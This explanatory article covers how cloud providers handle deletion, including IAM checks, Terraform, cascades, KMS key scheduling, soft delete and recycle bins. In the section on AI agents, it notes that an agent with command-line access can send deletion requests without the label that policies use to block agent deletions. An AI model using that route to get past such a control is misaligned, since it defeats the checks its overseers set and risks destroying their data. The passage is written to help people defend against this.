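# Scheduled deletion and recovery windows in cloud infrastructure

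## How deletion works in cloud services

Scheduled deletion and recovery windows protect against accidental data loss in the cloud. A recovery window is a fixed period after a deletion request during which someone can still undo the deletion. Scheduled deletion is one way to provide this window. The request puts an item in a pending state, and the provider destroys it on a set date unless somebody cancels. The large cloud providers, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, offer these and several related safeguards under a confusing variety of names.

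Scheduled deletion and recovery windows exist because deletion in the cloud is so easy. A company that rents its computing manages resources rather than physical machines and disks. A resource is anything a customer can manage through the provider, such as a virtual machine, a database, or a storage bucket full of files. The customer can create or destroy a resource with one short message over the internet.

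### The delete call

That message is a call to an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other software. AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, the reference page for the call that deletes a managed database, gives a complete example that fits in a single web address. The address contains the names of the action and the database, the time, an instruction to skip the last copy that AWS would otherwise make, and a cryptographic signature that ties the request to a set of credentials. The reply gives the database's status as "deleting". Nobody can cancel the operation after it begins.

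The request in this example does not ask AWS to keep the automated backups, so AWS follows its default and removes them immediately after deleting the database. The seven-day backup retention period listed in the reply does not delay this. The caller has also skipped the final copy, so the only copies sure to survive in that region are those someone made manually beforehand.

Before carrying out a request, the service checks whether the caller is allowed to make it. AWS's *How IAM works* describes this check for Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS permission system. IAM first matches the credentials to an identity, meaning the account, role or token under which the caller acts. It then gathers the details of the request: the action, the resource, the identity and its permissions, any labels on the resource, and circumstances such as the network address and the time. Finally, it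 compares these details with the customer's written policies. IAM denies requests by default. An explicit permission allows a request unless a higher-level policy fails to allow it too, and an explicit prohibition in any policy overrides every permission. The root user, the login that comes with the account, is generally allowed to do anything in that account.

The information used to authorize a deletion doesn't include the caller's reason for it. A policy can allow or deny a request based on a date or a label, but not based on whether the caller has confused the test database with the live one. Because a mistaken deletion is nearly always a valid request, it goes through if the caller has permission.

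The choice of tool also makes little difference to how a deletion request is handled. Microsoft explains that in Azure, the web dashboard, the command line and programming libraries all send API calls to the same management layer, which authenticates and authorizes them in the same way. Some confirmation steps exist only in the dashboard. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* instructs dashboard users to type "delete me" before they press the button. The command-line version needs only the database's name and a few options, so a script can run it without pausing for confirmation.

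With infrastructure as code, engineers can delete a resource without issuing an explicit delete command. In HashiCorp's Terraform, for example, they describe the resources they want in text files, and the tool keeps a record (the "state") of the real objects it manages. When an engineer applies the files, Terraform compares them with the state and makes the API calls needed to make the real resources match the files. According to HashiCorp's *Resource Behavior*, it creates anything that is in the files but not in the state, and destroys anything that is in the state but no longer in the files. The usual way to delete one resource, according to HashiCorp's instructions, is to remove its block of text and any references to it, then apply the files. A separate command destroys everything that Terraform manages from the current directory.

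Editing a setting can also delete a resource. Some settings can't be changed after a resource is created because the provider's API offers no way to do so. If an engineer edits one of them, Terraform destroys the resource and creates a new one. This may be routine for a web server, but a database can be replaced with an empty one unless the files also specify a copy to restore. OpenTofu, an open-source offshoot of Terraform, follows the same rule, though it also lets engineers mark a resource that the tool should stop tracking instead of destroying.

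AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands or API calls themselves, use the same calls. AWS runs a server that connects agents to its services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to tools, and says agents can reach over 15,000 APIs through it. Agents work under the same identities and permissions as people using the dashboard, and AWS stresses that authorizing an agent grants it no additional permissions. Authorization also removes none by default, so an agent given the credentials of a developer who can delete stored files can delete them too.

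AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. It points out that developers are given broad roles on the expectation that a person will recognize a production resource and think before deleting it. AWS has partly addressed this problem by having its own agent servers label the requests that pass through them, so that a policy can block deletions by agents and still allow them by people. But an agent with command-line access can send the same deletion request directly, without the label, and the policy won't block it.

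### Replicas, snapshots and backups

Cloud providers keep several copies of most data, but these copies mostly don't protect against mistaken deletion. A replica is a live copy that is updated to match the original, so that a service can continue when a disk or a whole data center fails. These updates also reproduce mistakes. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running reliable services, warns that "replication and redundancy are not recoverability". Databases that keep their replicas in sync copy a mistaken deletion to every replica, probably before anyone can isolate the problem.

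Replication copies an error faster than a person can notice it. AWS's *Disaster recovery options in the cloud* puts the typical replication delay for Aurora, an AWS database, at under a second between regions (separate geographic clusters of data centers) and much less than 100 milliseconds within one region.

Some replicas survive a deletion, depending on what the caller deleted. Deleting rows inside a database removes them from its replicas too, but if someone deletes the whole database, AWS turns each read replica in the same region into an independent database that keeps running. When a customer uses S3, the AWS file store, to copy files to a second region and then deletes a file at the source, S3 by default places a "delete marker" in the source bucket only, and the copy in the second region remains. These exceptions are useful but more accidental than planned, and AWS still advises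 customers who replicate to keep older versions or point-in-time backups.

A snapshot records the state of the data at one moment. It does not follow later changes, so it does not repeat a later deletion. A backup, in Google's usage, is any copy that engineers can load back into the application. That separates it from an archive, which a company keeps for auditors and may need a week to retrieve. Google describes a mixed scheme, with quick local snapshots every few hours that last a few days, and cheaper full and incremental copies every two days that last longer. (An incremental copy holds only what has changed since the previous one.)

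All such copies lag behind the live data. In Google's illustration, a transaction reaches a replica in seconds, while exporting a snapshot of the database takes 40 minutes and a full backup of the underlying file system takes hours. Anyone who restores from a copy loses the data written after it was made, and the restore probably takes as long as the backup did.

In practice, the terms "snapshot" and "backup" overlap. A manual snapshot of an AWS database serves as a backup and survives the deletion of the database. AWS deletes an automated backup with the database unless the caller asks to keep it or has replicated it to another region. The name of a copy is therefore a poor guide to whether it will outlive the original.

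### Cascades

The loss of those automated backups is a small example of a cascade, in which deleting one resource also deletes the resources that depend on it. Cascades save users from having to find every leftover part of a finished project and pay for any they miss. However, they can also delete resources that the user never thought about.

In Azure, customers place related resources in a container called a resource group, and deleting the group deletes everything in it. According to Microsoft's *Azure Resource Manager resource group and resource deletion*, the system first deletes resources nested inside others, then resources that manage others, then the rest. It sends a separate delete request for each resource, retries certain failures for 15 minutes by default, and then queries each resource to confirm that it is gone. Microsoft says that deleting a group is irreversible.

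An identity needs only permission to delete groups to delete a group and all the resources in it, not permission to delete each resource. Deleting the group also overrides any exclusion in the identity's role that blocks a specific kind of deletion. An identity that isn't allowed to delete a particular database directly can therefore delete it by deleting the group that contains it.

Azure rejects a request to delete a resource group if the group, or any resource in it, is locked. A connection to something outside the group, such as a virtual network that a machine elsewhere still uses, can also make the request fail. The customer must remove any backup data before deleting the group, whereas AWS by default deletes a database's automated backups along with the database. After deletion, Azure customers may be able to restore some types of resource, in certain cases only if they turned on the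 relevant setting beforehand. For other types, Microsoft suggests a support request but doesn't promise that it will succeed. AWS describes the lost automated backups as unrecoverable on its reference page for the delete call, but in its user guide it urges anyone who has deleted a database unintentionally to contact support at once, because recovery "might be possible for up to six days".

### One table's path through Google Cloud

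Google has published its deletion process in more detail. Suppose an engineer shuts down a Google Cloud project that contains a table of customer orders in Bigtable, one of Google's large-scale databases. Google Cloud (2024) divides the deletion into four stages.

Deletion begins with a request. Shutting down a project counts as a bulk request to delete every resource in it, so a table in the project enters the deletion process even if nobody requested its deletion specifically.

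The next stage is soft deletion. Google typically marks data for deletion immediately and aims to do so within 24 hours. It broadcasts a suspension signal to every product that holds part of the project, and the table enters an internal recovery period of up to 30 days, which Google provides in case of accidents and errors. When the period ends, Google sends the same products a second signal to begin the actual deletion, repeating it where necessary until each product has acknowledged it.

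The third stage is logical deletion from active systems, the production servers that handle live data. The deleted entries remain in a much larger structure on disk, and rewriting that structure to remove them takes a lot of computing resources. Google therefore does it at intervals, marking the space as free and overwriting it over time. It allows about two months from the deletion request, which is usually enough for two major rounds of this cleaning. For Cloud Storage, its file store, Google can also use the faster method of destroying the encryption key, which makes the data unreadable before it is overwritten.

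The last stage is expiry from backup systems. Google makes large combined snapshots of its active systems in daily, weekly and monthly cycles. A deleted table stays in these backups until they expire and newer ones overwrite them, because Google does not remove individual customers' tables from a snapshot. Google commits to completing this stage within about six months of the deletion request.

| Stage | What happens to the data | Stated time |
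|---|---|---|
| Request | A customer, or in some cases Google, asks for deletion | Start of the clock |
| Soft deletion | Google marks the data and may hold it for recovery | Marking within 24 hours (a goal); recovery period of up to 30 days |
| Logical deletion from active systems | Google frees and overwrites the space, or destroys the key | About two months after the request |
| Expiry from backups | Old backups reach their term and newer ones replace them | Within 180 days of the request |

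The two-month and 180-day periods both start at the original request, so they overlap. The white paper Google Cloud (2018) gave the same figures.

The 180-day limit is a privacy commitment about how long deleted data may remain on Google's systems, and it doesn't guarantee customers any minimum time to recover that data. Only the second stage is meant to allow recovery, and its "up to 30 days" is also a maximum, since the length depends on the service and the kind of request. The data may remain in backups for months afterwards, but Google keeps those backups to recover from its own disasters, such as the loss of a data center, and the deletion process gives customers no right to them. If Google has destroyed the encryption key, even Google can no longer read the data in the backups.

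### Devices that slow or stop a deletion

Providers have added safeguards at different points along this path. Scheduled deletion leaves a resource pending until a set date, when the provider destroys it unless someone has cancelled the deletion. Soft delete marks data as deleted and hides it from normal use, but keeps it restorable for a set time. Trash is a soft delete that end users can see and reverse themselves, like the deleted messages folder in an email program. A deletion protection flag makes every request to delete a resource fail until someone switches the flag off. A retention lock prevents everyone, or everyone below a given level of authority, from shortening a recovery window or destroying the data early.

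Scheduled deletion postpones the purge, the final destruction after which the provider cannot restore the data from that copy. Soft delete and trash also postpone the purge, but they hide the data from users in the meantime. If this breaks an application, people can notice the problem while the data is still recoverable. All three methods depend on somebody noticing the deletion in time. A deletion protection flag does not, because it rejects the deletion request, but it cannot help once a caller has switched it off and deleted the resource. A retention lock allows the original deletion but blocks attempts to shorten the recovery window.

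## Scheduled deletion of encryption keys

AWS requires customers to schedule the deletion of an encryption key at least seven days ahead, although they can delete a database with a single API call. The delay is a precaution, because one key may protect an enormous amount of data that nobody can read once the key is deleted.

AWS customers keep these keys in the Key Management Service (KMS), and other AWS services mostly use them indirectly. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* describes how this works for an encrypted disk. The disk service gets a second key, called a data key, from KMS and uses it to encrypt the disk's contents. It stores an encrypted copy of the data key alongside the disk, and only the KMS key can decrypt that copy. If someone destroys the KMS key, the data stays on the disk, but nobody can decrypt it.

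Backups offer little protection against the loss of a key, because they are usually encrypted with the same one. According to AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources*, encrypting a managed database also encrypts its logs, automated backups, read replicas and snapshots. Snapshots must use the same key as their database, and read replicas in the same region must too. Destroying the key therefore makes even manual snapshots unreadable, although they would have survived deletion of the database. Copies encrypted with another key remain readable, such as a replica in a different region or a snapshot that someone has copied and re-encrypted.

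AWS doesn't record how many items a key has encrypted, so customers can't easily find out how much they would lose by deleting it. They also can't rebuild an ordinary symmetric key, the kind that both encrypts and decrypts, even if they supplied the original key material and kept a copy. KMS ties each encrypted item to details unique to one KMS key, so a new key made from identical material won't decrypt it. Customers can recreate some other types of key, including public-key pairs, if they supplied the material.

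At first AWS avoided the danger of customers deleting keys they still needed by not letting them delete keys. Customers could only disable keys, and AWS didn't charge for disabled keys because they couldn't be deleted. When AWS introduced deletion, around November 2015, it required a wait of 7 to 30 days so that customers could check whether they still needed a key to decrypt anything.

### The states of an AWS key

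A key in normal use is in the "enabled" state. To delete it, someone with permission calls *ScheduleKeyDeletion* and may specify a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. The default is 30 days (AWS, *schedule_key_deletion*). The key then moves to "pending deletion", and AWS KMS rejects every request to encrypt or decrypt with it.

KMS also rejects requests to enable the key, disable it or schedule its deletion again, according to AWS's table of key states. Administrators can still look up the key, change its access policy and cancel the deletion. Anyone who wants an earlier deletion date has to cancel first and then schedule a new wait of at least seven days.

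AWS's *Cancel key deletion* explains that a key is "disabled" after its deletion is cancelled, and someone must enable it in a separate step before anything can use it. If an engineer forgets that step, the data is saved, but the outage continues.

If nobody cancels the deletion, KMS deletes the key along with its aliases (the readable names that point to it) and its metadata. The waiting period may be up to 24 hours longer than the one requested, so AWS advises customers to check the exact deletion time in the key's details and note the time zone. The extra day is a tolerance in AWS's process, so relying on it to save a key would be unwise.

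Each deletion leaves two entries in CloudTrail, the AWS log of API calls: one when the deletion is scheduled and one when KMS destroys the key. In the example in AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, a user called Alice schedules a deletion on 23 March 2021 with a 20-day wait. The entry records her identity, her network address, the key and the planned deletion date, 12 April. The sample second entry, in AWS's *DeleteKey*, identifies the caller only as "AWS Internal", so an investigator has to find the first entry to learn who ordered the deletion.

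If a customer has replicated a key across regions, KMS won't delete the original (the primary key) while any copy (a replica key) still exists. A primary scheduled for deletion before then enters a state called "pending replica deletion", in which it stops working but has no deletion date. It can stay in that state indefinitely, because its own waiting period begins only when KMS has deleted the last replica. For example, if a customer schedules a primary and its single replica for deletion on 1 June, each with a seven-day wait, KMS deletes the replica on 8 June and the primary on 15 June at the earliest.

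Mistakenly deleting a replica key is a smaller problem, because the customer can make another from the primary key. If customers want to remove the primary from one region but keep the replicas, they can first make a replica the new primary.

### The outage as a warning

When someone schedules a key for deletion in AWS KMS, the key stops working at once, but AWS waits between a week and a month before destroying it. A system that still needs the key therefore fails while someone can still cancel the deletion. If the key kept working until the last day, the system would run normally throughout the wait and first fail after the key was gone.

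Making the key unusable during the waiting period tests whether anything still needs it. If a working system fails, the person who scheduled the deletion, or a colleague, has a reason to reconsider. A delay that left the key usable would mostly help people who change their minds, and the person who scheduled the deletion probably believes that nobody needs the key. The dashboard procedure in AWS's *Schedule key deletion* warns users beforehand by having them tick a box confirming that the keys will become "immediately unusable".

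Scheduling a key for deletion causes an outage in any live system that depends on it. If a managed database has backups turned on, AWS stops it about two hours after detecting that it has lost access to the key. For the next seven days, an engineer can enable the key and restart the database. After that, the only option is to restore from a snapshot or backup. AWS can't stop a database that has read replicas or is itself a read replica, so these databases get no seven-day grace period and can only be restored from a snapshot or backup.

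AWS describes this timetable for disabled keys, but it presumably also applies to keys pending deletion, which are just as unusable. If so, an engineer who cancels a 30-day deletion on day 10 will keep the key and the data but will still have to rebuild the database from a backup. When a database reaches the final state, AWS tries to take a last snapshot, including anything written since the previous backup. That snapshot is encrypted with the same key, so it can't be read unless someone cancels the key's deletion.

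DynamoDB, another AWS database service, works similarly. If a customer disables a table's key or schedules the key for deletion, AWS makes the table inaccessible and emails the customer once it detects the problem. If the key remains unavailable for more than seven days, AWS archives the table.

How well the test works depends mostly on how often something uses the key. Suppose an engineer schedules two old keys for deletion at 15:00 on Monday 2 November 2026, with the minimum seven-day wait. A job that processes payment files at 02:00 every night needs one of the keys. The other decrypts the figures for a quarterly report, which last ran on 1 October and is next due on 4 January.

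| Time | Key used every night | Key used every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November, 15:00 | Stops working | Stops working |
| 3 November, 02:00 | The payment job fails | No effect |
| 3 November, 09:30 | A colleague reads the error, cancels the deletion, enables the key and reruns the job | No effect |
| 9 November, 15:00, or up to 24 hours later | In normal use | KMS destroys the key |
| 4 January 2027 | In normal use | The report fails, and its data is unreadable for good |

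The company loses a few hours of payment processing but still has more than six days left to cancel the deletion. It learns about the quarterly key eight weeks too late. The longest waiting period KMS allows, 30 days, would not have helped, because it would have run from 2 November to 2 December and ended a month before the report.

The time to notice a wrong key deletion is the time until something next needs the key, plus the time until news of that failure reaches someone who can cancel the deletion. The total must be shorter than the waiting period for that person to reverse the mistake. Suppose only a quarterly job uses the key. The job runs about every 91 days, so if the mistake falls on a random day, a seven-day wait has roughly an 8% chance of including the next run, and a 30-day wait has about a one in three chance. If the job does run during the wait, somebody still has to see the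 error and understand it before the wait ends.

### Systems that carry on without the key

A system can also be in constant use and show no fault, as with the encrypted disk described earlier. AWS says it uses the KMS key once, to decrypt the disk's data key, when a customer attaches the disk to a virtual server. The decrypted data key then stays in Nitro, the specialised hardware that encrypts everything the server reads from or writes to the disk. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* specifies that this copy exists only in volatile memory, on a single card, while the disk is attached.

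If someone schedules the KMS key for deletion, the server keeps running because the hardware uses the data key, not the KMS key. When someone detaches the disk, AWS removes the data key from the hardware, and the next attempt to attach the disk fails. During the waiting period, the customer can cancel the deletion, enable the key and try again, but once KMS destroys the key, the contents of the disk are lost.

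The mistake can take a long time to come to light. AWS says that a production disk may run for months or years without any KMS activity and still depend entirely on the key for a restart, a reattachment or disaster recovery. A busy server can therefore be a worse case than the quarterly report, which has a due date. Until the restart, the server can still read its own disk, so an engineer who discovered the mistake should be able to copy the files somewhere else, but nothing in the server's behaviour would prompt anyone to look.

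When a managed database loses its encryption key, AWS stops it within hours if backups are on. If backups are off, the database stays available until AWS detaches its storage, for instance during a modification or a recovery.

Public-key encryption uses a public key to encrypt data and a private key to decrypt it, and anyone can download the public key and use it outside AWS. Scheduling the pair for deletion blocks the private key but does not affect downloaded copies of the public one. AWS warns that people with those copies can keep encrypting messages without any error, and that nobody will ever be able to read those messages unless someone cancels the deletion.

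### Alarms, usage records and disabling first

A failed job is a useful warning only if someone who understands it finds out, and the job may just write an error to a file that nobody reads. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* explains how to have the error trigger an email. The customer sets up a filter that searches the CloudTrail log for the message that a key "is pending deletion", and an alarm that sends the email when the filter finds at least one match.

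Customers have to build this alarm themselves. Its email reports only that the alarm has changed state, so the recipient has to check the log to find out which key was involved and which operation failed. In the example above, the alarm would have sent an email at 02:00 on 3 November. It would not have gone off for the quarterly key, because no system tried to use that key during the waiting period. For the same reason, it can't detect a server running on a decrypted data key or a public key in use outside AWS.

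A notification sent when deletion is scheduled would cover all of these cases. AWS publishes a design that emails someone whenever a key becomes disabled or enters pending deletion, whether or not anything tries to use it. The recipient then has to recognise that the key matters. The owner of the quarterly report might well do so, but an administrator who receives dozens of these emails during a clear-out probably would not.

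Customers can also check a key's history before scheduling its deletion. Until recently this meant searching CloudTrail, which keeps an easily searchable history for only 90 days unless the customer has arranged longer storage. In April 2026, AWS began showing the date and type of each key's last cryptographic operation (AWS, 2026). The dashboard now displays this date when someone schedules a deletion, along with how many of the selected keys were used recently. A script that calls the API bypasses that page, but it can request the same data through a separate call.

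Customers can also automate the check. AWS provides a sample policy that prevents anyone from disabling a key or scheduling its deletion if the key was used in the past 365 days. This policy would have protected the quarterly key, which was last used 32 days before the engineer's clear-out, but it would not protect a key now needed only to unlock a disk that a customer attached two years ago.

AWS started tracking key use on 23 April 2026 in most regions, so a blank entry for an older key may only mean that nobody has used it since then. The records also can't show whether a key will be needed in the future. A company may have to keep a key for years to read old files for an auditor. AWS's *GetKeyLastUsage* advises customers not to rely on the date alone, and to disable a key before deleting it and watch the log for failed requests.

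Disabling a key causes the same failures as scheduling its deletion but doesn't start a countdown to deletion, so the customer can keep the key disabled until even the least frequent process has run. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* says that a key used by a quarterly process should stay disabled until that process has completed successfully, and only then be destroyed. Google adds that even this can't guarantee that a key is no longer needed.

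Disabling a key doesn't reveal a running server that still depends on it, so AWS tells customers to check directly that no disks or snapshots use the key, however long ago its last recorded use was. Disabling can also do lasting harm to systems that depend on the key, even though the key itself is safe. A managed database that nobody recovers within seven days reaches its final state whether the customer disabled its key or scheduled it for deletion, so a three-month trial could leave an overlooked database in need of a full restore.

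### Other providers' rules

Google Cloud, Azure and AWS Secrets Manager (which stores passwords and access tokens) use the same basic design as KMS. They differ mainly in how long the wait can be and who chooses it.

| Service | Range | Default | When the customer sets the length | Usable while pending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | 7–30 days | 30 days | In each deletion request | No |
| Google Cloud KMS | 1–120 days | 30 days | When creating the key | No |
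| Azure Key Vault | 7–90 days | 90 days | When creating the vault | No |
| AWS Secrets Manager | 7–30 days | 30 days | In each deletion request | No |

In the two AWS services, the person who requests a deletion also chooses the waiting period, though the customer can set a minimum by policy. In Google Cloud and Azure, whoever created the key or vault has already chosen it. Google Cloud's *Key version states* says that nobody can change the duration for an existing key. This prevents a hurried caller from choosing the minimum, but a customer who chose 24 hours, the shortest period for most keys, cannot lengthen it later for that key.

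Google's maximum of 120 days is long enough to include at least one run of any quarterly job. Azure's 90 days would have included the January report in the example, but is slightly shorter than the longest quarters, which have 92 days.

Google schedules the destruction of key versions rather than whole keys. Customers replace key material by creating a new version of the key. Once the new version becomes the primary one, it encrypts all new data, but each older version is still needed to read the data it encrypted. An outage is probably a weaker warning here, because an old version may go unused until someone opens an old file, and the main application can run normally for the whole 30 days. As with KMS, a restored version comes back disabled. After destruction, Google may need up to 45 days to clear the key material from its systems, but customers can't recover it during that time.

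Azure treats key deletion as a soft delete. Microsoft explains that a deleted key stays hidden in its vault for a set period, 90 days by default, during which authorised users can only list, recover or purge it. Key Vault purges the key automatically when the period ends. Someone with a special permission can purge it sooner, unless the customer has turned on purge protection. Microsoft chose the 90-day default to give users enough time to notice an accidental deletion.

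Azure customers can also delete a whole vault. Key Vault can restore the vault and its contents, but not the role assignments that determined who could use them. The customer has to recreate those, so applications may keep failing after the keys are recovered.

Secrets Manager follows nearly the same timetable as KMS. AWS says it "intentionally makes deleting a secret difficult". According to AWS's *DeleteSecret*, nobody can read a secret's value while its deletion is pending, and a restore request cancels the deletion. Unlike KMS, Secrets Manager has a force-delete option that lets a caller skip the wait. This difference makes some sense, since a company can often replace a lost password, but no new key will decrypt data encrypted with the old one. Deleting a secret's replica in another region takes effect immediately.

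The limits vary even within AWS, which runs a separate key service for payment companies. In that service, the waiting period ranges from 3 to 180 days, and the default is only seven. Deleting a primary key there also deletes its replicas in other regions, while KMS keeps the primary until the customer has removed every replica.

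## Soft delete and trash folders

With soft delete, the caller sends an ordinary delete request, and the service hides the data, keeps it restorable for a set time and then purges it. With scheduled deletion, the caller asks for the deletion to happen on a later date. An AWS key scheduled for deletion, for example, stays in the customer's list of keys until then, marked as pending. Because soft delete needs no special request, it also protects data deleted by old scripts.

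Snapshots, backups and version history (which keeps an earlier state each time something changes) also preserve old data, but they do so whether or not anything is deleted. If a virtual disk has a snapshot from midnight and someone deletes the disk at 15:00, restoring the snapshot loses fifteen hours of work, while soft delete returns the disk as it was at 15:00. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) gives this as a reason to use soft delete for disks. But if a faulty program had been corrupting the disk since noon, soft delete would return the corrupted disk, and the midnight snapshot would be the better copy.

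| Method | What it keeps | Who can see it | Who can restore it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash | Items the end user deleted | The end user | The end user | A time limit, or the user empties the trash |
| Soft delete | Data as it was at deletion, and on some services at overwriting | Authorized people who ask to see deleted items | Authorized people, or support staff | The recovery window closes, or on some services someone purges early |
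| Lazy deletion | Data that the customer's application deleted | The storage provider | The storage provider | The provider's own delay runs out |
| Scheduled deletion | The resource itself, often unusable | Anyone who can list the resource | Anyone allowed to cancel | The set date arrives |
| Version history | Earlier states of an item | Anyone allowed to list versions | Anyone allowed to copy an old version back | Someone deletes the version, or a rule expires it |
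| Snapshot | The state at one moment | Anyone with access to the snapshot | Anyone allowed to build a resource from it | Someone deletes it, or a rule expires it |
| Backup | A copy that engineers can load back into the application | Backup administrators | Backup administrators | Its retention period ends, or someone deletes it |

### Trash, soft delete and lazy deletion

Google's reliability handbook describes trash, soft delete and lazy deletion as defenses against mistakes by different groups of people. Trash is the main defense against errors by users, who can use it to reverse their own deletions. Gmail, for example, lets people retrieve messages from the trash for 30 days.

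Soft delete is the main defense against errors by the application's developers, and it also helps users who have already emptied their trash. The application hides deleted data from everything except administrative functions, such as user support, legal discovery and the recovery of hijacked accounts. Support staff can restore the data with a tool. Google uses soft delete in its most popular productivity applications because the support work would otherwise be unmanageable.

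Lazy deletion happens a level lower, in the storage system that the application runs on. When the application deletes data, it immediately loses access to it, but the storage provider keeps the data for up to a few weeks. Google treats this as the main defense against errors by the provider's developers, and as a second defense against errors by outside developers who use the storage.

Suppose a company runs an email service on rented storage that has lazy deletion. A customer deletes a message by accident and restores it from the trash without contacting anyone. A hijacker breaks into another customer's account, deletes all the mail and empties the trash, but the company's support staff can still restore the soft-deleted messages. Then an engineer writes a job to clear out closed accounts, but it selects open ones by mistake. The job sends delete requests straight to the storage system,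 bypassing the application's trash and soft delete, so only the storage provider still has the mail.

The engineer's mistake resembles those that Google says caused the worst sudden losses. In those cases, developers unfamiliar with existing code were working on deletion, especially in batch jobs that process large amounts of data. Google therefore recommends making soft delete hard for new code to bypass, for instance by using storage with this feature built in.

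Customers can't rely much on lazy deletion, because they can't see the retained data and have to ask the provider for it. Google Cloud may apply a similar internal recovery period to a deleted project, and Google's consumer privacy policy describes another of up to a month. According to Google's handbook, long lazy deletion periods are expensive for systems with a lot of short-lived data and impractical for those that guarantee prompt destruction. It also describes keeping soft-deleted data beyond 60 days as of doubtful value, since most problems have been discovered by then.

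### Version history as a substitute

Soft delete is still useful for files that have version history. Google found that version history helped to recover some corrupted data but was little use after most accidental deletions. Some systems remove an item's earlier versions when the item is deleted. Google's remedy is to apply soft or lazy deletion to the history as well.

S3, the AWS file store, keeps a file's older versions after an ordinary deletion if versioning is enabled. AWS's *Deleting object versions from a versioning-enabled bucket* explains that a delete request containing only the file's name adds a delete marker, which becomes the current version. Anyone who then tries to read the file gets a "not found" error. Removing the marker brings the file back.

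A delete request that specifies a version ID permanently deletes that version. The dashboard requires users to type "permanently delete" first, but the API does not. AWS publishes a sample Python function that deletes every version of a file with a single statement. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting versioning*, S3 generally cannot recover deleted versions.

S3 versioning protects well against a program that deletes a file by name. It protects much less against a cleanup script that empties a bucket completely, because such a script has to delete the old versions too. If nobody runs such a script, versioning can preserve data for much longer than soft delete, because old versions don't expire unless the customer sets an expiry date.

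Xe Iaso, who works for the storage company Tigris, dislikes delete markers for a different reason. In *Extending immutability*, Iaso (2026) argues that they seem to expose the workings of Amazon's database when customers need a simple way to undo a deletion. Tigris instead moves a deleted file's record to a separate recycle bin, with one entry for each deletion, and a restore moves the record back. This is probably easier to understand, but it doesn't make the data any safer from a determined caller, because Tigris also offers a call that permanently deletes an item from the recycle bin.

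Versioning and soft delete work better together. If a Google Cloud Storage customer enables both, deleting the live version of a file turns it into an old version, and deleting an old version soft-deletes it. The customer therefore still has a recovery window after a script deletes every version of a file. Microsoft recommends the same combination for Azure.

### Google Cloud Storage

Google Cloud launched soft delete for Cloud Storage in March 2024, automatically giving every existing and new bucket seven days of protection (*Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete*). In *Managing Cloud Storage soft delete at scale*, Google employees Noer and Roth (2024) explained that accidental deletions were too common and that much of the data in Cloud Storage was critical to customers' businesses.

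The seven-day default still applies to new buckets, according to Google Cloud's current documentation, except those that use Rapid Bucket, a high-speed product that stores data in a single zone and doesn't support soft delete. Customers can choose any period from 7 to 90 days, or turn soft delete off by setting the period to zero. An organization can also change the default for all its new buckets, including to zero.

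Some customers have turned soft delete off. Instaclustr, which manages databases for other companies, disabled it on its customers' buckets, partly to avoid the storage charge. The company considered the feature unnecessary because it already kept backups for seven days. Those backups help when someone deletes data from a database, but they appear to be stored in the same buckets, so deleted backup files would have no recovery window.

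Suppose a script wrongly deletes the file invoice.pdf. By default, the file disappears from ordinary listings, and nobody can read, change or overwrite the deleted copy. Authorized people can only restore it, or list it by explicitly asking to see deleted files. The same happens if someone deletes the file from the dashboard, an automatic rule deletes it because of its age, or a program overwrites it with a new file of the same name.

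On Tuesday an administrator turns off soft delete for the bucket. The change can take up to 30 seconds to take effect and applies only to files deleted after that. Google Cloud therefore still keeps invoice.pdf until 10:00 on 12 October, and not even the administrator can purge it sooner. But if someone deletes another file on Tuesday afternoon, it has no recovery window.

If someone deletes files and then turns soft delete off, the files can still be recovered for a time, but files deleted after it is turned off are lost. Google Cloud's *Set and manage soft delete policies* lists the permissions needed to change the policy, chiefly permission to update the bucket, which the Storage Admin role includes. An identity that can delete files but not update buckets can't turn soft delete off first.

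When an engineer restores a soft-deleted file, Google Cloud creates a new live copy in the same bucket and keeps the soft-deleted original until its recovery window ends. The restored file has a new creation date and goes into the Standard storage class, even if the original was in a cheaper one.

Engineers can also restore files in bulk, for instance everything deleted between two times. At launch, Google Cloud estimated the speed at about 10 million files an hour, so restoring a billion files would take roughly four days. A company with a billion files and the default window would have less than three days to notice the deletion and start the restore. Google recommends a longer window for very large buckets.

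Deleting the whole bucket is also reversible. Customers originally had to contact Google to have it recreated, but now they can restore it themselves. The dashboard can restore a bucket and its files together, while the command line and the API restore only an empty bucket, so customers must then restore the files separately. If someone deletes the entire project, soft delete can't restore any of its buckets or files, and the customer has to try to recover the project itself.

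### AWS and Azure

The AWS Recycle Bin covers virtual disks (which AWS calls volumes), snapshots of those disks, and machine images, which are templates for starting virtual servers. AWS didn't add disks until November 2025. The Recycle Bin doesn't cover files in S3.

AWS's Recycle Bin does nothing until a customer creates a retention rule. *How does Recycle Bin work?* describes rules that protect either resources with a certain label or all resources of one type in a region, except any excluded by label. The recovery window can be 1 to 7 days for disks and 1 to 365 days for snapshots and images. If a resource matches no rule when it is deleted, the deletion is permanent. According to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, a customer's first rule for a type of resource in a region may take some time to start working.

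Once a resource is in the bin, nobody can purge it early. The bin also holds resources that other AWS services delete, such as old snapshots removed by a backup tool. AWS's *Amazon EBS launches Rule Lock for Recycle Bin to prevent unintended changes* (2022) announced a lock that stops people from changing or deleting a region-wide rule.

AWS's notifications are less helpful. AWS sends a "deleteVolume" event only after a disk is permanently deleted from the bin, not when the disk enters it. An alarm based on this event would therefore go off too late to recover the disk.

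Azure's closest equivalent to Google Cloud Storage is Blob Storage, where a file is a "blob" and a bucket is a "container". Microsoft offers soft delete for blobs with a recovery window of 1 to 365 days. As with Google, changing the window affects only later deletions, and turning the feature off leaves already soft-deleted blobs recoverable. When a program overwrites a blob, Azure usually saves the old contents as a soft-deleted snapshot.

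Blob soft delete can't restore a blob if its container has been deleted. That requires container soft delete, a separate feature that restores only whole containers. Microsoft turned it on with a seven-day window for new storage accounts created in its dashboard (Microsoft, 2021). Neither feature helps if someone deletes the storage account that holds the containers, so Microsoft recommends locking the account.

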